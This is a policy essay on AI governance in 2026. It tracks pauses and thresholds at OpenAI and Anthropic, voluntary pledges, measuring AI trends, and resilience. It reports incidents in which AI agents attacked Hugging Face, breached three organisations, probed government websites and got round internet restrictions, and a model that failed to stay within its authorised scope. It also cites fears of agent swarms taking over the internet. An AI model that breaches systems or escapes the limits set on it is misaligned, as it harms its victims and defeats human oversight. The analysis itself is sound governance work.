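The table lists the main decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI entries draw on the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra*, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, and the Press Trust of India. The Anthropic entries draw on Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and The Straits Times'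 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

| Date | Decision | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability | Precaution, with no known incident |
| 24 February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | Competition |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls | Astra's capabilities, less than three weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents |
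| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic reported halting external cyber tests and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations |
| 1 September | OpenAI declared Astra Critical and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers | Astra's capabilities |
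| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that had got round internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run and a 14-day waiting period for new models | No incident, according to Amodei |

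Until November, the broad pauses in training came after incidents, while test results mainly determined what customers could use. The reasons for these decisions aren't always clear. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier cases in which agents probed US government websites. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra might have received less attention without the summer's incidents.

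OpenAI went from its High cyber threshold to Critical in about seven months, and its agents attacked Hugging Face seven weeks before it reached Critical. This doesn't prove that the Critical threshold was too high, because the cyber thresholds are based on the attacks a model could carry out, not on whether agents stay inside a test environment. A company can follow its thresholds correctly and still have none that covers the first danger to occur.

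Reaching Critical also didn't stop the release. Two days later, OpenAI began giving selected customers access to a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. The value of such a threshold therefore depends on the safeguards it triggers.

Amodei's September essay combines a trend with an incident. He writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If capability doubles every four months, the agents would be about three to eight times as capable by then. He treats the attack as evidence of how agents might behave, and the trend as evidence of how soon the same behaviour could become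 far more harmful. Using a small incident this way is better than waiting for a large one, although his forecast depends on how capability translates into damage, which nobody has measured.

### Pledges that a company can change

One weakness of voluntary thresholds is that the company that sets them can also remove them. In February, for example, Anthropic changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

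The cost-loss rule helps explain why. Suppose a pause costs a company 1 and averts a loss of 20 to the whole world, including 2 to the company. The pause makes sense for the world if the probability of the loss is above 5%, but for the company only if it is above 50%. If rivals carry on and the pause therefore averts only half the loss, the company's threshold rises to 100%. A company could sincerely believe that the danger is serious and still expect to lose more than it gains by pausing alone.

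Amodei's proposals would change this calculation by having companies slow down together. His first step is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would let companies check whether their rivals keep their promises. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed and would admit such evaluators too. But according to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

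In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would impose a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and may extend that period over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he wants the car to stop. He had understood Amodei's first essay as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be a closer description.

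Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a far more dangerous level. Under Anthropic's rule, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less if older models can do much of the same research in the meantime. That falls far short of the goal Amodei set in September, an "extra year or two" that he said could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to that goal.

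Anthropic's other measure, delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January, is the best candidate for a pause prompted by a trend. The Straits Times quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay. He also said that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Earlier in November, METR had published its finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

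However, METR's publication can't have been the original reason for the delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, and said it needed to protect the model from theft. The post adds that no outsider had seen the original schedule, that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risks. But a delay that outsiders can't check gives competitors little reason to slow down too.

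In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's call for legislation but thinks Amodei hasn't proven his assumption that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. If they can't, extra weeks of careful work won't be enough, and a threshold should trigger a halt rather than another safeguard.

### A Keeling curve for AI

If enough people come to trust a measurement, it can prompt action without any threshold. The best-known example is the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt (2026) describes worldwide monitoring of temperature and carbon dioxide as the foundation of modern climate policy. He suggests that METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's figures on training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year,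 could similarly help people plan for AI.

Steinhardt acknowledges that it is less obvious what to measure for AI than it was for the climate, where scientists understood how emissions cause warming and so had an obvious reason to measure carbon dioxide. Nguyen and Fithian add that the Keeling curve records a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a model and a set of tasks. They nevertheless credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown before the incidents of summer 2026, and they name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the campaign's advocates.

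The climate record also shows how slowly measurement can lead to action. Governments didn't agree on binding emission targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 39 years after the measurements began, and Steinhardt thinks cheap wind and solar power probably did more than anything else to reduce emissions. Methane measurements have led to much faster action. Satellites can trace a large leak to a particular company, which now often repairs it within days. By analogy, a finding that a named model can escape from a named company's test environment should be easier to act on than a curve for the whole industry.

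Steinhardt wants standardised tests for behaviour such as deception, with public results. Laws such as the EU's AI Act already require developers to evaluate their models, but without shared tests each developer largely decides how to measure its own. The work involved is an obstacle, since a single set of evaluations can take METR months of staff time.

Some critics think publishing capability trends makes the problem worse. Investors read the same charts as regulators. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that the performance of AI agents on long tasks was the exponential curve to bet on, and Nguyen and Fithian presume that METR's chart has convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. The precedent is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore said in 2000 had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up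 with the predicted rate.

METR's chart can't have caused the acceleration of 2024, because METR first published it in March 2025. It may have attracted investment since then, but AI companies also have their own tests and sales figures to show investors, so the size of the effect is unknown. The objection is weaker for measures of risk. Regulators would learn a great deal from a chart of how often agents escape from their test environments, and it would give investors little reason to spend more.

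### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare for harm than restrict AI because of a forecast. They call this resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand shocks and keep working. They want governments to fund research on risks, improve early warning, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. These measures would be useful whether progress speeds up or stalls. Under the cost-loss rule, they have a low cost and bring benefits even if the feared harm never comes.

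Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds two examples. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding some kinds of software weaknesses. Governments didn't ban these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer. To guard against biological attacks, governments could require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

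Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that restrictions can outlast the reason for them. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed much of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Acting early can therefore also cause lasting harm if a government is slow to give up the powers it takes.

Their own examples show some limits of resilience. They concede that early internet worms and attacks caused serious damage before defences caught up, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, but they expect restrictions on access to gain a few months at most, since freely available models soon catch up. Those months can help defenders who are ready to use them, but a hospital that needs a year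 to replace its old systems has to start before the warning comes.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It grants that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons, including the need to keep improving defences as attackers improve. The case for resilience is weakest for harm that nobody could recover from, because resilience relies on limiting and repairing damage.

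A related approach is to prepare for strong measures without yet taking them. *Radical Optionality* warns that delay, though tempting when AI's future is uncertain, has its own risks. The Institute for Law & AI's case for keeping options open assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but does not rely on a precise forecast. A government could, for example, hire technical staff and pass a law that sets out when it may halt a training run. With the hiring and lawmaking already done, it could respond months sooner if the trend continues, though it will have spent some money on unused powers if the trend levels off.
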